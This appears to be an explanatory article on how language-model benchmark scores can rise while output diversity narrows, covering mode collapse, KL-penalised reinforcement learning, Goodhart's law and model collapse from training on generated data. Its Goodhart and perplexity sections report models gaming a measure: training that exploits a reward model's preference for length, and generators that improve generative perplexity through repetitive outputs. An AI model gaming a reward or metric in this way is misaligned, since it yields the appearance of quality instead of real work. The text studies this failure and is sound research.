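# When AI benchmark scores rise while the range of a model's outputs shrinks

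## What does it mean for a model to score well and still lose diversity?

Developers compare language models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the average mark for its individual answers. Diversity is a property of many answers taken together. It can mean how many different people, ideas or methods appear when a model answers the same request repeatedly, or how many kinds of request it handles well. Because scores and diversity describe different things, a model's score can rise while its diversity falls.

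In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked each of ten models a hundred times to write a short article about a well-known physicist. Meta's Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking every time. A grader reading any one of those articles would have little to object to, since Hawking was a well-known physicist. The researchers used a Wikipedia list of 1,077 names as a rough inventory of valid answers. Across six versions of the request (article, biography, poem, story, quotation, bare name), the ten models together named 70 physicists, about 6% of the list.

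Llama 4 could write about more physicists than it did in response to the plain request. In another version of the test, the researchers opened a new conversation each time and told the model to avoid everyone it had already named. Over a hundred rounds, it produced articles on 58 different valid physicists.

### Distributions, sampling and the tail

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities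 form the model's output distribution, and someone who asks once sees a single draw from it.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws each token. A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% keep those probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%.

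Raising the temperature, an obvious remedy for sameness, hardly changed the number of different people Google's Gemini 3 wrote about when Kirsten and colleagues tested it at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Its story about a chemist featured Antoine Lavoisier at both 1.0 and 1.5, though the version at 1.5 had a new title and livelier prose. The reason may be that the model's probabilities are far more lopsided for the person than for the wording. Suppose that one name has 99.9% of the probability when the model picks a person, and a single rival has the remaining 0.1%. A temperature of 1.5 raises the rival to only about 1%. Probability is spread much more evenly across the later choices of adjective and phrase, so the extra randomness changes those first.

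The tail of a distribution consists of outcomes that are individually rare but may together make up a sizeable share of the probability. The support is the set of outcomes with more than negligible probability. A hundred answers of "Hawking" in a row do not prove that the support contains only him, because such a run would occur about one time in twenty even if all other physicists together held 3% of the probability. The support also depends on the prompt, as the 58 names show.

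Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a tail in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 replies from 15 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and used a language model to label what each reply compared time to.

| Time is compared to | Replies | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 604 | 80.5% |
| a sculptor | 138 | 18.4% |
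| a pickpocket | 123 | 16.4% |
| a weaver | 102 | 13.6% |
| fire | 45 | 6.0% |
| nine others, from currency to shadow | 7 to 31 each | 0.9% to 4.1% each |
| 23 rarer comparisons, together | 45 | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offer several metaphors.

Entropy condenses such a table into one number. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number, which is how many equally likely outcomes would be just as diverse. For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues obtain an effective number of 6.23. But 132 of the replies, mostly from five of the models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, the effective number drops to 1.86, and 85.1% used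 the river.

The effective number alone doesn't show the shape of a distribution, though. A distribution with one outcome at 80% and twenty others at 1% each has an effective number of 3.0, the same as three outcomes at a third each. To tell whether a tail exists, one has to look at the largest share as well.

### What the score leaves out

A benchmark commonly marks one answer per question, so its score estimates the average probability that a single answer passes. The score doesn't depend on which of the passing answers the model gave. This is harmless for a sum or a date, because only one answer passes. Kirsten and colleagues point out that most benchmarks assume a single correct or preferred answer, and they checked that assumption against 500 short questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A language model labelled about 75% of the questions as having more than one valid answer.

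Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often what the user needs. Someone who wants one example of a physicist loses nothing by getting Hawking. The lack of variety matters when a class of students gives the same model the same request and every essay is about the same man, or when a learner would benefit from a second method. The researchers' mathematical example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has at least 200 published proofs. In ten attempts each, the models kept giving Euclid's.

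It is harder to say how much sameness is too much, because that requires a baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and used embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other) to measure how close the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases the average similarity exceeded 0.8. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that this baseline is too low. Pairs of answers that express quite different ideas in response to the *same* question have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8.

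Even after the correction, the same-question pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But nobody in this exchange has a matched set of human answers. People have long described time as a river, and a crowd of them might have produced the metaphor nearly as often. The models' concentration on one metaphor is well established, but whether they are narrower here than people is still open. The sampling also narrowed the outputs slightly, because Jiang and colleagues set top-p to 0.9. At each step, this setting keeps only the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so some rarer outputs were excluded before they counted.

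### Two kinds of narrowing

The word "narrowing" covers two changes. A model may give fewer different outputs for the same prompt, as happened with the physicists. Or it may answer fewer kinds of prompt well. For example, it may still solve school algebra and write good English summaries but give worse answers than before about a small country's history or a rare disease. In the notation above, the first change concentrates p(y | x) for a fixed prompt x, and the second shrinks the set of prompts x for which most of the probability falls on good answers.

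A model can lose variety in its answers to a single question without losing whole subjects or languages, and the reverse is also possible. A model that always proves theorems the same way may still prove a great many of them, and one that loses its Swahili may still write varied English verse. A test that marks one answer per question can't detect the loss of variety, however many questions it has. The loss of a subject can show up, but only if the test includes that subject and reports its score separately, because a large gain on common subjects can outweigh a small loss on rare ones in the average.

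*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) broke down the answers of 27 models on 155 topics into individual claims about the world, measured how varied the claims were, and compared topics tied to 12 countries. On those national topics, the models' stored knowledge reflected English-language sources more than local-language ones. This is a gap at one point in time, and it would count as narrowing only if an earlier model had known the local material better.

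### Three collapses, and two things they are not

Writers on this subject use several similar terms. Model collapse happens when developers train models on text or images that earlier models made. Over successive rounds, the models "gradually lose information about the real data distribution" (*Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, 2025), starting with the rare cases in its tails. Mode collapse happens when a model concentrates on a few typical outputs, whatever the cause. Researchers first described it in image generators, but the term now often refers to chatbots trained on human preferences. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that it persists in chatbots because the default output gets visibly better, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

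Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing" over time of "the set of information available to humans" (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). This narrowing affects people and can happen without any change in a model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then writes an article from it by hand. A detector of machine-written text would not flag the article, because a person wrote the prose, but the article repeats the model's choice of films to the next reader.

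Overfitting is a different failure, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples and so does well on them but badly on new ones. A held-out test, made of questions that the developers kept out of training, exposes it. A mode-collapsed model can pass that test, because the answer it gives most often may also be good on new questions. An overfitted model stays too close to its training data, whereas a mode-collapsed one has dropped much of it. Model collapse also moves a model away from the original human data, and it can begin while the typical answer is still fine. Knowledge collapse concerns what people read, and a model that isn't overfitted can still contribute to it.

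Leaked test questions are a separate problem. When a benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, the score overstates the model's ability, and a new set of questions removes the advantage. None of the three collapses requires a leak. A narrowed model would still score high on new questions because it has the ability the benchmark measures, but the score doesn't reflect the range of its outputs.

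### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual name for trouble between a measure and its purpose. In "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which the Reserve Bank of Australia published with the papers of its July 1975 Sydney conference, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people quote a later, broader version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on auditing in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who credited the idea to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

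Neither wording explains why the measure stops being reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores partly selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal variant, the measure tracked the goal over the range where people had observed both, but optimisation pushes past that range to where the relationship differs.

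In the causal variant, an intervention raises the measure without advancing the goal. A teacher who drills test technique raises marks without teaching much of the subject. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to language models. Informative answers may tend to be long, but if a scorer has learned to favour length, training a model to score well yields longer answers that are no better. The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

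Suppose developers want both accuracy and range, but their benchmark measures only accuracy. The regressional variant explains little of the loss of range, because if range were unrelated to accuracy, choosing the top scorer would leave range unchanged on average. The causal variant explains how raising the score can itself reduce range. Even if the model learns nothing new, training can raise its score by moving probability towards the answer most likely to pass and away from the alternatives, including good ones. The benchmark doesn't penalise this loss because it doesn't measure range.

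The extremal variant of Goodhart's law plausibly contributes too. High scores and a broad range of outputs may well have gone together among models that differed only in how much text they were trained on, but that relationship need not hold for a model trained heavily on the score itself. The adversarial variant applies when a developer tries to rank high on a leaderboard whose readers care about something other than rank.

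*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure further is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the disagreement between goal and measure, meaning how often the two differ by a very large amount. A model whose score rises while its range stays the same is at worst a weak case, but the case is strong if each gain in score removes alternatives that users needed.

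Much narrowing may happen without anyone trying to raise a benchmark score. Kirsten and colleagues do not identify why Llama 4 produced a hundred answers about Hawking, and nothing in their results suggests that Meta was chasing a benchmark when it trained the model. The preference could come from Hawking's fame in ordinary web text, from machine-written text in the training data, or from the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers. Goodhart's law applies only loosely to such cases because nobody was trying to raise the measure. The average score for single answers is the same whether a model can write about one physicist or a thousand, so a developer who tracks only that average will not detect the difference.

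## Why can a score rise while the tail disappears?

The explanation starts with how an average works. Suppose that a grader gives answer y a grade g(y), and that the model produces y with probability p(y). The model's expected score on the question is

S(p) = Σ p(y) g(y).

The score is linear in the probabilities of the answers. Moving one percentage point of probability from answer a to answer b changes the score by 0.01 × (g(b) − g(a)), where g is an answer's grade, however likely b already was. No term depends on how widely the model spreads its probability, so a model that always gives the best-graded answer gets the highest possible score.

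Suppose a question has ten valid answers, one graded 1.0 and the other nine graded 0.9. A model that gives all ten equally often scores 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and its effective number of answers is 10. A model that always gives the first answer scores 1.00, and its effective number is 1. Under pass/fail grading, all ten answers would pass and both models would score 1.00, so the more varied model scores lower here because of the finer grading scale.

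The same sum appears in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model maximizes expected reward alone by putting all its probability on the best answer, or on several if they tie. Neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration of the alternatives would change this. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one, but reply that a full distribution also contains information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

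Adding a second metric does not protect the range of outputs if that metric also grades outputs one at a time, as Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) prove in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*. If we plot every possible output as a point, with its two grades as coordinates, a model's two average grades are a weighted average of these points. The results that models can achieve therefore fill the convex region that the points span. The best trade-offs lie on the boundary of that region, which consists of corners and the straight lines between them. A model needs one output to reach a corner and two to reach a point on a line. It can therefore achieve any balance a developer wants between the metrics with at most two different outputs. By the same geometry, at most k outputs are enough for k such metrics.

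Amin and colleagues therefore had a language model read eight outputs together and sort them by content. On their ten-point diversity scale, a generator with only two distinct outputs can't score above 3.3. The linearity argument also doesn't apply to pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k can fall while first-try accuracy rises.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs collapsed. By the third weekly window, the repeat rate had reached 0.60.

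### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Developers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p₀) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀ is the old distribution and q the new one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Training then tries to maximise

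J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p₀),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that those two properties of the divergence are enough to find the best q. Define a candidate distribution

p_β(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p_β(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Put this into J(q), and the terms in p₀ cancel:

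J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖p_β).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals p_β, so p_β is the unique optimum. Under p_β, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

The ten-answer example shows the effect of β. Start with all ten answers equally likely and use the grades as rewards.

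| β | Probability of the top answer | Average score | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 0.911 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 0.923 | 2.23 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 45.1% | 0.945 | 1.89 | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 94.3% | 0.994 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) Most of the loss happens between β = 0.1 and β = 0.02, because the effect of β depends only on its size relative to the gap between rewards, which is 0.1 here. The penalty preserves the spread when β is much larger than the gap, but hardly does so when β is much smaller.

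In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, the weight on the KL penalty. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every answer with some probability before training keeps some at the optimum, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will almost never be sampled.

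The result is different when the rewards tie, as they do when a checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose that a model starts with a standard proof at 60%, an unusual proof at 6% and wrong answers at 34%. As β shrinks, the wrong answers disappear and the proofs approach 90.9% and 9.1%, still ten to one. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that lowering β never raises the unusual answer's probability relative to the standard one's, but it doesn't reduce it either.

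The balance between answers with nearly equal rewards is more fragile. By the formula, an answer that starts out a hundred times less likely than another needs an extra reward of β ln 100 to become equally likely. At β = 0.001 this is only 0.0046, so a scorer that very slightly favors one style could decide which answers survive. GX-Chen and colleagues use this sensitivity to counter the loss of range by giving good but unlikely answers exactly the bonus they need.

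Some developers remove the penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out and cites recent work that found its effect on reasoning tasks negligible or counterproductive. When the penalty's weight, β, is zero and all correct answers earn the same reward, every mixture of correct answers scores equally well on the training objective, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

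### Rare questions in an average

An average over questions has a similar weakness, because each type of question counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose 98% of a benchmark's items are common and 2% are rare. A model that gets 80% of the common items and 60% of the rare ones right scores 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 60 = 79.6%. After more training, it gets 83% of the common items and none of the rare ones right, so it scores 0.98 × 83 + 0.02 × 0 = 81.3%. A gain of just over 1.2 points on the common items would have been enough to offset the drop from 60% to zero on the rare ones.

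If both groups get equal weight, the score falls from 70% to 41.5% instead of rising. The original average estimates how often a typical request succeeds, while the equal-weight average estimates how well the model handles each kind of request. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) makes this distinction for classifiers and adds that reweighting need not lower a score, because rare cases are not always the hard ones.

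The weighting affects what a model learns as well as how it scores. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) constructs a family of classification problems with rare subclasses. As their share of the data shrinks, a linear model trained for average performance loses accuracy on its worst subclass, which falls to zero at least in proportion to that share. Training for the worst subclass instead keeps this accuracy close to 100%. This proves that neglecting rare subclasses can be the best way to optimize an average, though a large language model has far more capacity than a linear classifier to do well on both rare and common ones.

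A model's average score can stay the same while the items it gets right change. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, then cite nearly unchanged accuracy as evidence that nothing was lost. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used public test records to compare 1,707 pairs of results, each from a compressed model and its original on the same task. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. Across all pairs, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy.

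Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, repeating the comparison with five random samples of the data used to tune the compression. Their average accuracy differed by only 0.58 points because the 9.1% of problems that only the first version got right were nearly offset by the 8.5% that only the second got right. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons, but this kind of cancellation is general.

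These figures do not show that the lost items were rare. Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models under 11 compression methods and found that common knowledge degraded relatively more than tail knowledge. An average can therefore hide damage to either kind of knowledge, and finding out which was damaged requires checking the individual items.

Observing rare outputs reliably takes a large sample. The chance of missing an outcome of probability 1% in n independent draws is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 draws. For an outcome of probability 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 draws. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses per model and question, and a 1% answer is missing from a sample of that size about 60% of the time.

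Those numbers are only for seeing the outcome once, and detecting that it has become rarer takes larger ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions with the proportions above, 20 questions are rare and the first model gets about 12 of them right. Losing all 12 lowers the total by 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of an 80% score, about 1.3 points. The loss is therefore hard to distinguish from noise in the total, though someone who had labelled the rare questions would notice it immediately.

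### Held-out and generative perplexity

Perplexity seems better suited to detecting a lost tail because it depends on the model's probabilities rather than on a few sampled answers. However, the term refers to two quantities, which respond to narrowing in opposite ways.

Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text that it has not seen. At each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If P is the distribution of real text and q the model's distribution, the expected loss on a whole text is

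H(P) + KL(P‖q).

The entropy H(P) depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model. Only the divergence varies, and it is zero only when the model matches the real distribution exactly. A model that drops the tail therefore has a higher loss than one that matches the distribution, and the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs.

For a partial loss, the price is small. Suppose that 1% of real continuations belong to the tail, and that a model cuts their probability tenfold, to 0.1%, while scaling up the rest from 99% to 99.9%. The extra loss is

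0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.014 nats,

which raises perplexity by 1.4%. Better prediction of common words can easily outweigh that. The price is lower still if the tail consists of topics and not of tokens. A writer chooses the subject of an article once, so in a text of 1,000 tokens the same 0.014 nats spread out to 0.000014 per token, or 0.0014% of perplexity.

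*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case in which the harm did not appear in the score at first. Zhang repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text that included its own output, and measured the entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of examples. Over three rounds, entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.12 while held-out perplexity improved from 30.9 to 25.2. In the fourth round perplexity jumped to 50.1, and by the tenth it was 208.

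A model that has learned its subject better should be more certain, so falling entropy alone is not a bad sign. Comparing entropy with the loss is more informative. A perplexity of 30.9 corresponds to a loss of 3.43 nats, which is close to the initial entropy, as expected when a model's confidence matches its accuracy. By the third round, the loss was 3.23 nats but the entropy was only 2.12. If Zhang's entropies are also in nats and his fixed examples resemble the held-out text, the model had become badly overconfident before its perplexity rose above its starting value.

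*When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that the average loss can give the tail too much weight, because a few very surprising tokens can dominate it. The paper reports that cutting off the tail during training can improve the quality of generated text, as judged by a language model, while making the average loss worse. It recommends the median loss as a guide to typical quality. But a median would remove the already weak penalty for losing rare tokens, which is presumably why the paper also tracks the 95th percentile.

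Generative perplexity swaps the roles. The model under test, G, writes the text, and a second, fixed model, R, scores how predictable it is. Researchers use it mainly for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over a series of steps and for which the exact probability of a text is usually too hard to compute. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), Franca and Tong write the expected loss as

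H(G) + KL(G‖R).

The first term is now the entropy of the model under test, so a model can improve its score by becoming less varied. The whole expression is an average of per-output grades, where each grade is the log-probability that R assigns to the text. By the linearity argument, a generator gets the best possible score by always producing the text to which R assigns the highest probability.

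Suppose R assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three one-token texts. A generator that reproduces R perfectly has a generative perplexity of 2.80, while one that always writes the first text gets a better score of 2.00. If the real distribution is the same as R, the second generator's held-out perplexity is infinite.

Franca and Tong built a real counterpart, Periodic-400. It lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, so every output is the same string of disconnected words. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Presumably the scoring model can easily predict the list once it begins to repeat.

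To catch repetition, researchers usually also report the entropy of the token frequencies within each output. Periodic-400 does well on this measure too, scoring 5.93 against 5.48 for genuine text, because each output contains many different words, but the measure can't detect that all the outputs are identical. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) says that entropy catches extreme cases but finds that minor differences in entropy lead to entirely different rankings of models.

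The same problem affects comparisons between trained models. Amin and colleagues compared a standard diffusion model, MDLM, with DiDi-Instruct, a faster model derived from it by further training. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times better in all eight comparisons, but the researchers' default language-model judge never rated its quality higher and always rated its outputs as less diverse. In one comparison, DiDi-Instruct scored 2.0 for diversity and MDLM scored 6.6. The researchers noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

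Still, better generative perplexity does not always mean narrower content. Amin and colleagues lowered MDLM's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9 and used less precise random numbers, both of which make rare tokens rarer. At 64 steps, generative perplexity improved from 154.9 to 41.3. Token entropy fell, but judged diversity rose from 8.28 to 8.79, partly because fewer outputs were unusable. In a 16-step version, the usable outputs also covered more distinct content. Groups of eight outputs are much too small to show what happened to rare words.

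In that study, lowering the temperature worsened held-out loss in all 15 settings tested, while generative perplexity improved by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

### From what scores allow to what training does

The arithmetic proves that a score can rise while a model narrows, and that in some cases the highest score requires narrowing, but it does not prove that training causes it. Real training stops well short of the optimum and changes weights that all the answers share, so whether a model narrows depends on the steps training takes as well as on where the optimum lies.

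*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on an idealised learner that picks one outcome from a list and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The push on each outcome is its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. If two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, a wrong one has 20%, and rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, so the gap between them widens even though they are equally good.

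Sinha and colleagues' equation implies that when all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and their probabilities don't change. This is an exception to the paper's conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. The drift toward collapse also slows as wrong answers disappear. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective so that its optimum restores the original ratio between equally good answers.

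The effect appears in the paper's experiment as well as in its equations. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a model trained with GRPO, a standard method, put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by the estimated frequency of its outcome led the model to cover all four regions.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more varied. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and each of ten correct answers 1% of the time, its effective number is 1.7. Training that removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in proportion raises the effective number to 10. In the reweighting formula, lowering β reduces entropy only while more likely answers tend to have higher rewards. In this example, the most likely answer has the lowest reward.

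A related theory predicts the change in entropy at each training step from the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this prediction against training runs and found generally small correlations. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than developers use. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) finds that reinforcing better-than-average answers tends to reduce entropy, but that choosing updates selectively can maintain entropy while rewards still improve.

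The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning preserves whole subjects better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to cover every new example, it can pull probability away from what the model already knew. Reinforcement learning can instead shift some of the model's own answers towards a higher reward and leave its older knowledge alone.

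## What happens to the tail when models train on generated data?

A model's range of outputs can also shrink when nobody is optimising a score. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, partly because human text is running short and partly because the web already contains so much machine-written text. If each model in a series learns from the output of the one before, rare outcomes can disappear because a sample may miss them by chance.

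Developers train a first model on human texts, a second on texts generated by the first, a third on texts generated by the second, and so on. To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose that every model learns perfectly, meaning that it gives each outcome a probability equal to that outcome's share of its training set.

An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from a sample of 1,000 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, and so does every later model. If the outcome instead appears two or three times, the next model overestimates its probability. These overestimates balance the losses on average, but later samples can reverse only the overestimates. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that an outcome with initial probability q eventually vanishes with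 probability 1 − q and otherwise becomes the only outcome left.

A common measure of diversity is D = 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two random draws differ. In a sample of size n, the expected square of an outcome's new share is p² + p(1 − p)/n. Summing over the outcomes gives

expected new D = (1 − 1/n) × old D.

Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, in which gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. With samples of 1,000, D falls by 0.1% per round and halves after about 693 rounds.

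Rare outcomes disappear much faster than that. Suppose one outcome has half the probability and 500 others have 0.1% each. The first sample of 1,000 will miss about 184 of the 500, but the expected value of D falls only from 0.7495 to 0.7488, because D is calculated from squared probabilities, which give rare outcomes almost no weight.

### How quickly rare words disappear

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how long a word lasts in this idealised loop. If the word occurred c times in the original data, it survives k rounds with probability 1 − exp(−c × gₖ). Here g₁ is 1, and each later value is 1 − exp(−g) of the one before. The formula gives these chances of survival:

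| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The number of rounds before a word disappears therefore grows roughly in proportion to its original count, so a word of a given frequency lasts longer in a larger corpus. In a trillion words of text, a word with a frequency of one in a billion occurs about 1,000 times and would almost certainly still be present after a hundred rounds.

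Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Position* about total collapse, the point at which only one outcome remains. The expected number of rounds before this happens is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that it would take trillions of models before anyone noticed the collapse. But total collapse is the last stage of the process, and a word or fact that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the corpus is.

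Both calculations also assume that models sample from their unmodified probabilities. *A Tale of Tails*, a 2024 paper on scaling laws, points out that low temperatures and top-p sampling narrow the tail or cut it off. This can shrink the tail much faster than chance does. If one outcome is 100 times as likely as another, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the ratio in the generated text to about 720 to 1. If the next model learns that ratio and also generates at 0.7, the ratio becomes 12,000 to 1, and after a third round it is nearly 680,000 to 1. Larger samples don't help, because this effect isn't due to chance.

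Top-p sampling can remove an outcome in a single round by preventing the model from producing it. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic training data, cites earlier theory in which collapse cuts the tail off instead of thinning it evenly. The paper concludes that a detector should examine the tail rather than averages.

### Early and late collapse

Real models also make errors that don't come from sampling. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Statistical approximation error is the chance loss from sampling, which disappears as samples grow. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can lead to the wrong solution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. These errors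 can compound from round to round. Shumailov and colleagues call the stage when a model starts to lose the tails early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

For their language experiment, the researchers used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the results. They tested two settings, five times each: later rounds included either none of the original data or a random 10% of it.

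When 10% of the original data was kept for training, performance got only slightly worse. When none was kept, the paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This seems to mean that perplexity rose by 40%, although the starting value of 20 doesn't match the 34 given elsewhere. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

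Later models produced more sequences to which the first model gave a high probability, as one would expect if the tail were disappearing. But they also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to check whether repeated phrases were the cause, and perplexity doubled.

The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the full distribution. This probably sped up the damage, so their result provides little evidence of how fast chance alone would remove rare words.

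Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the OPT models collapsed in either sense that the paper defines. By their reading, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They think the result shows that invented material appeared, not that real tails disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar mismatch in the theory in Shumailov and colleagues' paper. The paper proves that if each model in a series is a bell curve fitted to samples from the previous one, the spread shrinks to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the tails disappear.

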